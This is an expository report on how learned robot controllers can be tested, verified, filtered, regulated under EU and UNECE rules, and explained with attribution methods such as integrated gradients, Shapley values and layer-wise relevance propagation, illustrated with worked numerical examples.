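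The robots that broke the 100-metre record in August 2026 failed more visibly. Smith (2026), in *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time*, reports that Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds, and that the robots ran into a padded wall at full speed after the finish line and needed help. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that roboticists consider speed on a known course far easier for a machine than folding laundry. The race measured only the time to the finish line, and spectators could see without an explanation that the robots failed to stop safely. An engineer would still have to find out whether the controller braked too late or the legs couldn't brake hard enough, because the repairs are different.

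### How much can testing show?

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If Swift had finished all 25 of its races against people without a crash, that would have shown only that it crashes in fewer than about 12% of races.

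The same formula applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot fails less than once per million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand robots. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million hours in total.

A simulator can run three million hours of trials much faster, but then the bound applies only to the simulated robot. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, an assumption that can fail badly, as CoinRun shows. It assumes too that the policy stays the same, which is no longer true after each retraining. Testing is therefore good for measuring frequent, mild failures, such as dropped parcels, but poor for ruling out rare disasters.

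Explanations can help engineers apply test results to conditions they haven't tested. If they can show that a network's output doesn't depend on the lighting, hours of driving at noon also count as evidence about driving at dusk. Otherwise, they have to test both.

### Proofs and overrides

Formal verification replaces trials with a proof. The engineer chooses a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and a program tries to prove that

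$$\pi(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

or else to find an input that violates the rule. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford University did this for networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 units of a kind that is either on or off for a given input, so in principle there were $2^{300}$ combinations to check. Their program ruled out large numbers of combinations at once. It proved several rules and found an input that broke another.

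Swift's control network, with 256 units, is about as large. But to extend a proof about one output to a whole flight, engineers must also model the drone and the air around it, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. Camera input makes such proofs harder still, because nobody can define "a pedestrian" as a set of pixel values.

A safety filter leaves the network unproven and checks its commands as they come out. If a command would lead to danger, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one:

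$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a - \pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ keeping the robot safe.}$$

For a sprinting robot, "safe" could mean being able to stop before the wall. At speed $v$ and with maximum deceleration $b$, a robot needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 metres per second in the final. If it could decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, the filter would have to start braking about 13 metres before the wall at that speed. If the wall were closer than that to the finish line, the filter would slow the robot during the race and perhaps prevent it from setting the record.

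Such a filter works without an explanation of why the network chose a command, and people can read its rule. But somebody has to foresee the danger, and the robot has to sense where the wall is. A cautious filter also reduces the performance that made the policy worth using.

The table compares how each approach would cope with the failures above.

| Failure | Ordinary tests | Formal verification | Safety filter | Explanation |
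|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups | Missed it | Far too many positions to cover | No simple rule to enforce | People understood the flaw after an attacker had found it |
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Cannot show it while the coin stays at the end | Needs a definition of "coin" in pixels | Does not apply, since nothing dangerous happens | Could show that the coin made no difference |
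| Sprinting robots hit the wall | One run is enough | Possible with a good model of the legs and track | Brakes in time, if the legs can | Could help engineers choose the repair |

Explanation is most useful on CoinRun, where the right test is easy to run but hard to think of. For the sprinting robots, a filter would help more than any explanation of what happened inside the controller.

### What a person can do in 20 milliseconds

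Safety filters also have the advantage of speed. Suppose a policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds, about Ace's reaction time. It would issue 11 commands in the time an elite player takes to react to a ball, and 125 in the roughly two and a half seconds it takes to read a ten-word explanation. A faster explanation method wouldn't help, because the delay comes from the person. Robbins makes a similar point about automated cars, whose drivers may not become aware of a situation in time to act.

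People can therefore use explanations before or after a movement, but not during it, when only another program is fast enough to step in. Beforehand, engineers can study the policy in simulation, decide where it may operate and write the rules for a filter. Afterwards, investigators can feed the recorded sensor readings back into the same network and change them one at a time.

When decisions are slower, people may have time to act on an explanation. A coach with a few seconds between rallies could read the reason for Ace's next instruction on aim and spin and still have time to change the instruction.

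## What do laws and technical standards require?

The European Union has unusually detailed rules on explaining AI systems, and they bind any company that sells a robot there, including the Chinese makers of sprinting humanoids. Which rules apply to a learned controller depends mostly on the kind of product it controls and whether people's safety relies on it. Except in aviation, how engineers trained the controller matters less.

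### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it covers a robot's control policy. Its strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Most of these requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The provider must also give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a provider whose robot has no such capabilities apparently has nothing to describe.

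Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. People are too slow to oversee a robot's individual motor commands, so the overseer has to oversee whole tasks.

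A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Robots more often qualify through product safety law. They do so only if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an independent body to assess the product.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The requirements now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027).

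The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply", apart from some rules on supervised trials. Those articles mostly deal with classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. Therefore, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to an industrial robot arm.

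Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028". They must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and incident reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws to Section B, but the final text moved only the machinery law.

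Surgical robots are medical devices and stay in Section A, so Articles 13 and 14 will apply to many of them directly. However, the Commission may limit individual requirements if medical device law already provides equivalent protection. A robot model already on the market in August 2028 is also exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the policy alone would count as such a change.

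### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, comes closest to requiring a robot to give reasons. Manufacturers must comply from 20 January 2027. The regulation covers most robots that are not vehicles or aircraft, but it excludes weapons, many household appliances, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so a prototype like Sony AI's Ace might be exempt.

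The Regulation's own Annex III sets out safety requirements, including one for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. "Where relevant", manufacturers must design such machinery to give its operators understandable information about its plans, including "what it is going to do and why".

This duty is narrow. It appears under ergonomics, among principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It covers planned actions, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a robot arm hit a shelf a minute ago. The Regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, which excludes people just walking past. If the state of the art makes an objective in Annex III unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

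The duty also doesn't explicitly require accuracy. Suppose a warehouse robot announces that it is turning left because the aisle ahead is blocked. The message is easy to understand, but it misleads the operator if it comes from a fixed list of phrases and the network turned for some other reason. The stricter definition by Winfield and colleagues, which requires honesty, would rule this out. Authorities may come to read the Regulation the same way, but its wording doesn't require them to.

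For the same self-evolving machinery, the control system must also allow the "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" of software that ensures a safety function. The data must be available for one year, "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Manufacturers must also enable a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. If a retrained policy counts as safety software, the log would help an investigator find out which version was running.

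An injured worker can't use this duty to demand the records, but under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but this will probably be harder if its own engineers can't tell why the robot moved as it did.

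The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" behaviour, so it is unclear how many learned controllers have it. A policy trained in simulation and then frozen does not evolve after sale. The Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests that the behaviour must keep changing and that a frozen policy is excluded. But it also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", which could describe any trained network. A robot that continues to learn at the customer's site is covered on either reading.

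Machine-learning systems of this kind need an independent assessment if they themselves ensure safety functions. If a learned policy moves an arm, but a conventional scanner and speed limiter stop the arm when someone comes near, the policy would probably not need that assessment. It would then probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, since needing an independent assessment is one of the Act's two conditions for high-risk status. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to leave the opaque network out of the safety function and use a safety filter with a rule that people can read.

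The Omnibus clarified the other condition by defining a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or property. AI meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function, but a policy that swings a heavy arm near people could still qualify because its failure could endanger them.

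### Decisions about people

Article 86 of the AI Act creates what is often called a right to explanation. A person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

This right does not cover motor commands, because it applies only when a deployer takes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The torque at a robot's elbow joint is not a decision by a hospital or warehouse about anyone. If the arm hits someone, the effect on them is serious, but it results from an accident rather than a decision about them.

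Article 86 of the AI Act also applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover robots that are high-risk only as products. It exempts listed systems that are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These are among the listed uses closest to physical control.

The right could matter to people who work alongside robots. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour. If a warehouse used such a system to move slow workers from the robot arms to lower-paid tasks, a worker could ask what part the system had played in the decision. The explanation would cover the software that rated the worker, not the policy that controlled the arms.

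Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which does not contain Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk under Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

Since 25 May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has bound organisations that process personal data. Under Article 15, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has a similar condition. A delivery robot that swerves around a pedestrian may process images of that person, but the swerve is very unlikely to have such effects.

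The EU Court of Justice interpreted these words in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment indicated that the customer might not pay. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. Telling the customer to what extent changes in the personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company objects that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

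The judges in the credit case had to decide what counts as explaining an opaque calculation, and they preferred a comparison of outcomes over the calculation itself. Engineers can make the same kind of comparison for a robot by changing a sensor reading and checking whether the movement changes.

### Aircraft

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has gone further than these laws in defining explainability. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines this as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. EASA distinguishes operational explainability, for people such as pilots who use the system in flight, from explainability for development and after operations, which serves engineers, certifiers and investigators. But the paper is a guide for companies preparing for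 approval, and EASA says it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". How much explanation is appropriate depends on the safety and operational context.

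EASA also sorts AI systems by how much they do without people:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information and have no link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems can decide and act under a person's oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA published its first proposal for formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, which aviation law must take into account but does not apply directly. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal prepares companies for future rules on Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. A drone like Swift falls outside the proposal both because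 it learned to race by reinforcement learning and because it flies without a pilot's help.

EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Its list of recent work for the September conference includes only the first proposal.

In June 2026, however, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August. Companies that want approval for a learned flight controller can use the draft to see what EASA may expect, but they have no final specification to meet.

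### Road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover cars, and the AI Act places them under Section B of its list. Many countries, including those in the EU, use rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) to approve new car models. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance on motorways while the driver does something else. It applies whether engineers wrote the control software by hand or trained it.

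A manufacturer seeking approval must give the authority "a simple explanation" of the system's functions and control strategies, together with its safety analysis. The car must also record certain events, such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Each record includes the date, the time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list. If the system switched off, for example, the reason might be that the driver took the wheel. An investigator could use these records to work out whether the car or the driver was in control, but not why the controller braked late.

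UNECE has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and aims to adopt it in mid-2026. The draft relies on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from tests and other evidence that the system is safe enough, and on monitoring once the cars are on the road. This approach suits learned controllers better than a code review would, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving that disasters are rare.

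### Voluntary standards

The draft that Winfield and colleagues described became IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from an international engineering association. It is binding only if a customer, a regulator or the company itself adopts it. It sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The designer chooses a level for each group, and an assessor can check whether the robot reaches it.

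For users, a manual and training material are enough for the lower levels. At level 3, the user can ask the robot for a brief explanation of what it has just done. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A robot with a learned policy can easily reach the lower levels, but the higher ones require an explanation method that works on the network, and the standard doesn't provide one.

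The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on explanation methods, including post hoc ones. It covers explanations in the form of numbers, pictures, text and examples, and matches them to their audience and to stages in a system's life, from design to retirement. Companies can use it to choose a method, but they are not required to.

### The duties compared

Most of the duties in the table concern instructions, evidence, records and oversight. Article 86 of the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation's rule on planned actions, the GDPR and the higher levels of IEEE 7001 do mention explanations, reasons or logic. But a company could meet the binding requirements without explaining the network's computation to anyone. Such an explanation probably wouldn't satisfy the GDPR, since the Court of Justice rejected step-by-step calculations that an ordinary person couldn't follow.

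| Rule | Who must comply | What they must provide, and to whom | From | Does it cover a learned robot controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions and means of oversight, for deployers | 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Many surgical robots directly; machinery through delegated acts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most systems in the Act's Annex III | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision, for the person affected | 2 August 2026 formally; 2 December 2027 in practice | Rarely |
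| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | Manufacturers | What the machine will do and why, for operators | 20 January 2027 | Yes, if its behaviour is "self-evolving" |
| Machinery Regulation, records | Manufacturers | One year of data on safety decisions, for authorities | 20 January 2027 | Only if it is self-evolving and ensures a safety function |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other businesses | Evidence, for an injured claimant, if a court orders it | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes |
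| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisations that process personal data | The logic of an automated decision, for the person affected | 25 May 2018 | Rarely |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Companies seeking aviation approval | Evidence that the AI is trustworthy, for authorities | Still a proposal | Not if it learned by reinforcement |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Car manufacturers | Safety documents for authorities; a record of events | January 2021 | Yes, for lane keeping on motorways |
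| IEEE 7001 | Anyone who adopts it | A chosen level of transparency for each of five groups | Voluntary | Yes |

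## How can a movement be traced back to sensor readings?

An engineer can test whether a sensor reading influenced a torque by changing the recorded reading and running the network again. Attribution methods extend this idea by scoring every input. Each method explains one number at a time, such as the torque at one joint, by dividing it among the inputs. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is that number and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the network's inputs.

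The readable one-joint controller from earlier is small enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose that its motor can't deliver more than 1 newton metre in either direction:

$$\tau = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(-1,\ 2e - 0.5\,\omega\right)\right).$$

Here $e$ is the desired angle minus the actual angle, and $\omega$ is the angular velocity. With an error of 1 radian and a velocity of 1 radian per second, $2e - 0.5\omega$ is 1.5, so the motor delivers its maximum torque of 1. How much of that torque comes from the error, and how much from the velocity?

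### Gradients

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how much the output changes, per unit, when one input changes very slightly. This is sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Below the motor's limit, the torque is four times as sensitive to the error as to the velocity, but a large velocity can still contribute more than a small error. Gradient times input takes the size of the reading into account:

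$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

With an error of 0.4 and a velocity of 0.6, the scores are 0.8 and −0.3, which add up to the torque of 0.5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that several attribution methods give these same scores whenever a network behaves linearly.

The method fails when the motor reaches its limit. A slightly larger error no longer changes the torque, so the gradient is zero and both inputs score zero, even though the motor is producing its maximum torque. The gradients of deep networks can also be erratic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that receives consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of its "barbell" output changes much faster than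 the output itself. A robot's scores could also fluctuate rapidly while its arm moves smoothly.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids the zero scores. The engineer chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of any signal. The method then averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

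$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

For the small controller, a natural baseline is a joint at rest at its target, with zero error and zero velocity. On the path from this baseline to the actual reading, the torque reaches its limit two-thirds of the way. The torque's gradient with respect to the error is 2 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the error's score is 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. Likewise, the velocity's score is −0.5 × 2/3 = −0.33. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the actual torque and the torque at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

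A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores add up. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), Yu, Yang and colleagues computed integrated gradients at every time step for the 64 sensor inputs of a simulated four-legged robot. They then expressed the importance of each kind of input over the whole motion as a percentage of the total.

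Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only the straight line satisfies certain natural requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness under four other sets of requirements. An engineer still has to decide whether those requirements suit the question.

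### Changing the inputs

Occlusion replaces one input at a time with its baseline value and records the difference:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

Setting the error to zero lowers the small controller's torque from 1 to −0.5, so the error's score is 1.5. Setting the velocity to zero raises $2e - 0.5\omega$ to 2, but the motor still delivers 1, so the velocity's score is 0. The scores add up to 1.5, although the actual torque is 1. Each score is still correct as a measure of one narrow thing, whether the torque would have been different without that input.

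Occlusion doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it works even when a controller's supplier keeps them secret. Changing one input gives that input's scores for every joint's torque at once, whereas gradient methods need a separate backward pass (a calculation from the output back to the inputs) for each torque. With camera images, engineers usually cover patches rather than single pixels. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores concentrated on a picture's main subject only when the patches were large.

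LIME, another method of this kind, changes many inputs slightly at random and fits a linear formula to the outputs. As Samek and colleagues write it, the method finds the weights $v$ that minimise

$$\int \left[f(\xi) - v^{\top}\xi\right]^2 dp_x(\xi),$$

where $p_x$ is the distribution of the random inputs $\xi$ around $x$. The score of input $i$ is then $v_i x_i$. If none of the random changes brings the motor below its limit, LIME is as blind to the error and velocity as the plain gradient. According to Hickling, Zenati and colleagues' *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022), LIME and a family of Shapley-based methods called SHAP are the most frequently used methods for scoring inputs.

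### Shapley values

Occlusion removes each input while all the others are present. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to share winnings among players in a game, averages over every order in which the inputs could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. In the simplest version, the unknown inputs are set to their baseline values. The small controller has two inputs, so they can be added in only two orders. If the error comes first, it raises the torque from 0 to 1, and the velocity then changes nothing. If the velocity comes first, it lowers the torque from 0 to −0.5, and the error then raises it by 1.5. Averaged over the two orders, the error contributes 1.25 and the velocity −0.25.

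| Method | Score of the error | Score of the velocity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

Each row is correct by its own definition, but even the two methods whose scores add up to the output's change from its baseline value can disagree. Suppose a mobile robot drives at the lower of two speed limits, 1 metre per second from its front sensor and 3 from its rear sensor, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients attributes the whole speed to the front sensor, because only that sensor's limit held the robot back. The Shapley value attributes half to each sensor, because the robot would not move if either limit were 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with the same arithmetic and concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

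*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It recommends publishing scores with the choices behind them, such as the baseline.

Computing the exact Shapley value requires evaluating $v$ on all $2^d$ sets of inputs. Eight inputs have 256 sets, and the 64 inputs of Yu and colleagues' robot have about 18 billion billion. KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, evaluates $v$ on a sample of the sets and fits a linear formula to the results.

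### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network. It starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its value, then divides this among the units in the layer below, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Researchers have proposed many rules for the division. The z-plus rule comes from Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*:

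$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j, \qquad w_{ij}^{+} = \max(w_{ij}, 0).$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. Unit $j$ passes all its relevance down, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. The derivation assumes that the activations $x_i$ are never negative. This holds inside many networks because their hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero in place of any negative number.

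The z-plus rule is better treated as a convention for dividing credit than as a proven account of the network. Kim and Choi used it for one of their experiments because of its "solid theoretical background", but that confidence now looks misplaced. The rule comes from approximating each layer by a straight line around a "root point", an input to that layer at which the relevance is zero. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) showed that if the root points may vary with the input, a suitable choice can justify any explanation. If they stay locally constant, the method reduces to something like gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf also found that many root points in a small network lay outside the region where the approximation is valid.

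The scores from relevance propagation also depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that produce the same output for every input but receive different relevance scores. Two controllers could therefore move a robot identically in every situation and still have different explanations.

The table compares how much computation the methods need. The amount for relevance propagation depends on the software, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that it was at most ten times the original computation.

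| Method | Cost of explaining one torque | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gradients and a baseline |
| Occlusion | One forward pass, plus one for each input | Inputs, outputs and a baseline |
| LIME | One forward pass for each random sample | Inputs, outputs and a range for the random changes |
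| Shapley value | $2^d$ sets of inputs if exact; if sampled, grows with the number of inputs and of sampled orders | Inputs, outputs and a baseline or recorded readings |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass, plus some overhead | All weights and activations |

A one-minute recording of a seven-joint arm at 50 steps per second contains 21,000 torques. Explaining them all with integrated gradients, at 300 points each, would take 6.3 million gradient calculations. That is manageable for a small network but slow for a vision-language-action model.

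### From image classifiers to robot arms

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers. Kim and Choi wanted to measure how much their robot arms relied on camera images and on joint readings, and they identified two problems with applying such methods to an arm.

Equal torques at different joints move the end-effector (the working end of the arm) by different amounts. In a straight arm with two identical uniform links, turning the shoulder by a small angle moves the fingertip twice as far as turning the elbow by the same angle. But the shoulder has to turn eight times as much inertia, so if the other joint is locked, a brief torque at the shoulder moves the fingertip only a quarter as far as the same torque at the elbow. Adding up the raw scores for the two torques would therefore overstate the importance of whatever influenced the shoulder torque.

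Kim and Choi therefore multiply the scores for each joint $j$ by an importance factor,

$$\alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_{t,j}}{\tau_j},$$

where $\Delta p_{t,j}$ is the distance the end-effector would move at time step $t$ if only torque $\tau_j$ acted. They calculate it from a model of the arm's dynamics and geometry. Because the relevance from joint $j$ adds up to the size of its torque, multiplying by $\alpha_j$ makes it add up to a quantity proportional to the movement that the torque causes. The weighted scores thus divide up movement instead of torque. If no model is available, Kim and Choi set every factor to 1, on the assumption that equal torques turn the joints by equal angles. Even under that assumption, a shoulder would move the fingertip further than an elbow, so the fallback leaves the problem unsolved.

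The second problem is that a robot's inputs and outputs can be negative. A classifier's pixels and class scores can all be made positive, but joint angles, velocities and torques vary around zero. If an input raises one torque and lowers another, its positive and negative relevance can cancel, making the input seem unimportant. The denominator in the z-plus rule may also be zero.

For the output layer, Kim and Choi flip the signs of the weights leading to a negative torque, so that the rule divides up the torque's absolute value. With $z_{ij}^{+} = x_i \max(w_{ij},0)$ and $z_{ij}^{-} = x_i \min(w_{ij},0)$, the new rule is

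$$R_i = \sum_{j:\,R_j>0} \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j \;+\; \sum_{j:\,R_j<0} \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\,|R_j| .$$

Here $R_j$ is the torque at joint $j$ itself. The first sum covers the positive torques and the second covers the negative ones.

In a simple example, two hidden units have activations 1 and 2. Their weights are 3 and −1 to the first torque, and −2 and −0.5 to the second, so the torques are 3 − 2 = 1 and −2 − 1 = −3. The first torque is positive, and only unit 1 has a positive weight to it, so unit 1 receives all of that torque's relevance. Both weights to the second torque are negative. The plain z-plus rule replaces them with zeros, which makes its denominator zero. The modified rule divides the torque's absolute value, 3, giving 2 to unit 1 and 1 to unit 2.

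| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance from torque 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance from torque 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with equal joint factors | 3 | 1 |
| Total with joint factors 1 and 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The example also shows two weaknesses of the rule. Hidden unit 2 gets no relevance from the first torque, even though switching it off would raise that torque from 1 to 3. The rule assigns relevance only to contributions in the direction of the result, not to those that opposed it. The scores are also all positive now, so they no longer show whether an input pushed a joint forwards or backwards.

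For a layer that receives negative inputs, Kim and Choi flip the sign of each negative input together with its weights, which leaves their product unchanged:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(x_i w_{ij},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(x_k w_{kj},\,0)}\,R_j .$$

The modified rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to the positive products $x_i w_{ij}$. Suppose hidden unit 1 got its activation of 1 from a joint angle of −0.4 with weight −2 and a velocity of 0.2 with weight 1. The products are 0.8 and 0.2. The plain rule would assign no relevance to the angle because its weight is negative. The modified rule divides the unit's relevance of 2 into 1.6 for the angle and 0.4 for the velocity.

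Montavon and colleagues had already proposed rules for inputs that can be negative. One divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so an input's share of a unit's relevance doesn't depend on the input's current value. Another requires each input's lowest and highest possible values, which a robot's joint limits could supply.

Nobody knows the true relevance of an input, so Kim and Choi compared the z-plus rule with relative attributing propagation, which also tracks negative influence, and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network. Agreement between the three methods is reassuring, but they could still share an error.

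### What should the baseline be?

A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A robot arm may have no such state, because if it has to hold itself up against gravity, most of its resting postures need some torque.

A reading of zero doesn't mean that information is missing. Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline always has to be a possible input value, so a network can't distinguish a real zero from a placeholder. A joint angle is zero wherever the manufacturer put the mark. Suppose a torque is twice the difference between a desired angle of 1.0 and an actual angle of 0.6, so the torque is 0.8. Gradient times input gives the desired angle a score of 2.0 and the actual angle a score of −1.2. If a technician moves the zero mark by 0.6 radians, the readings become 0.4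 and 0. The torque is the same, but the scores are now 0.8 and 0, as if the actual angle had played no part. Relevance propagation also uses zero as an implicit baseline.

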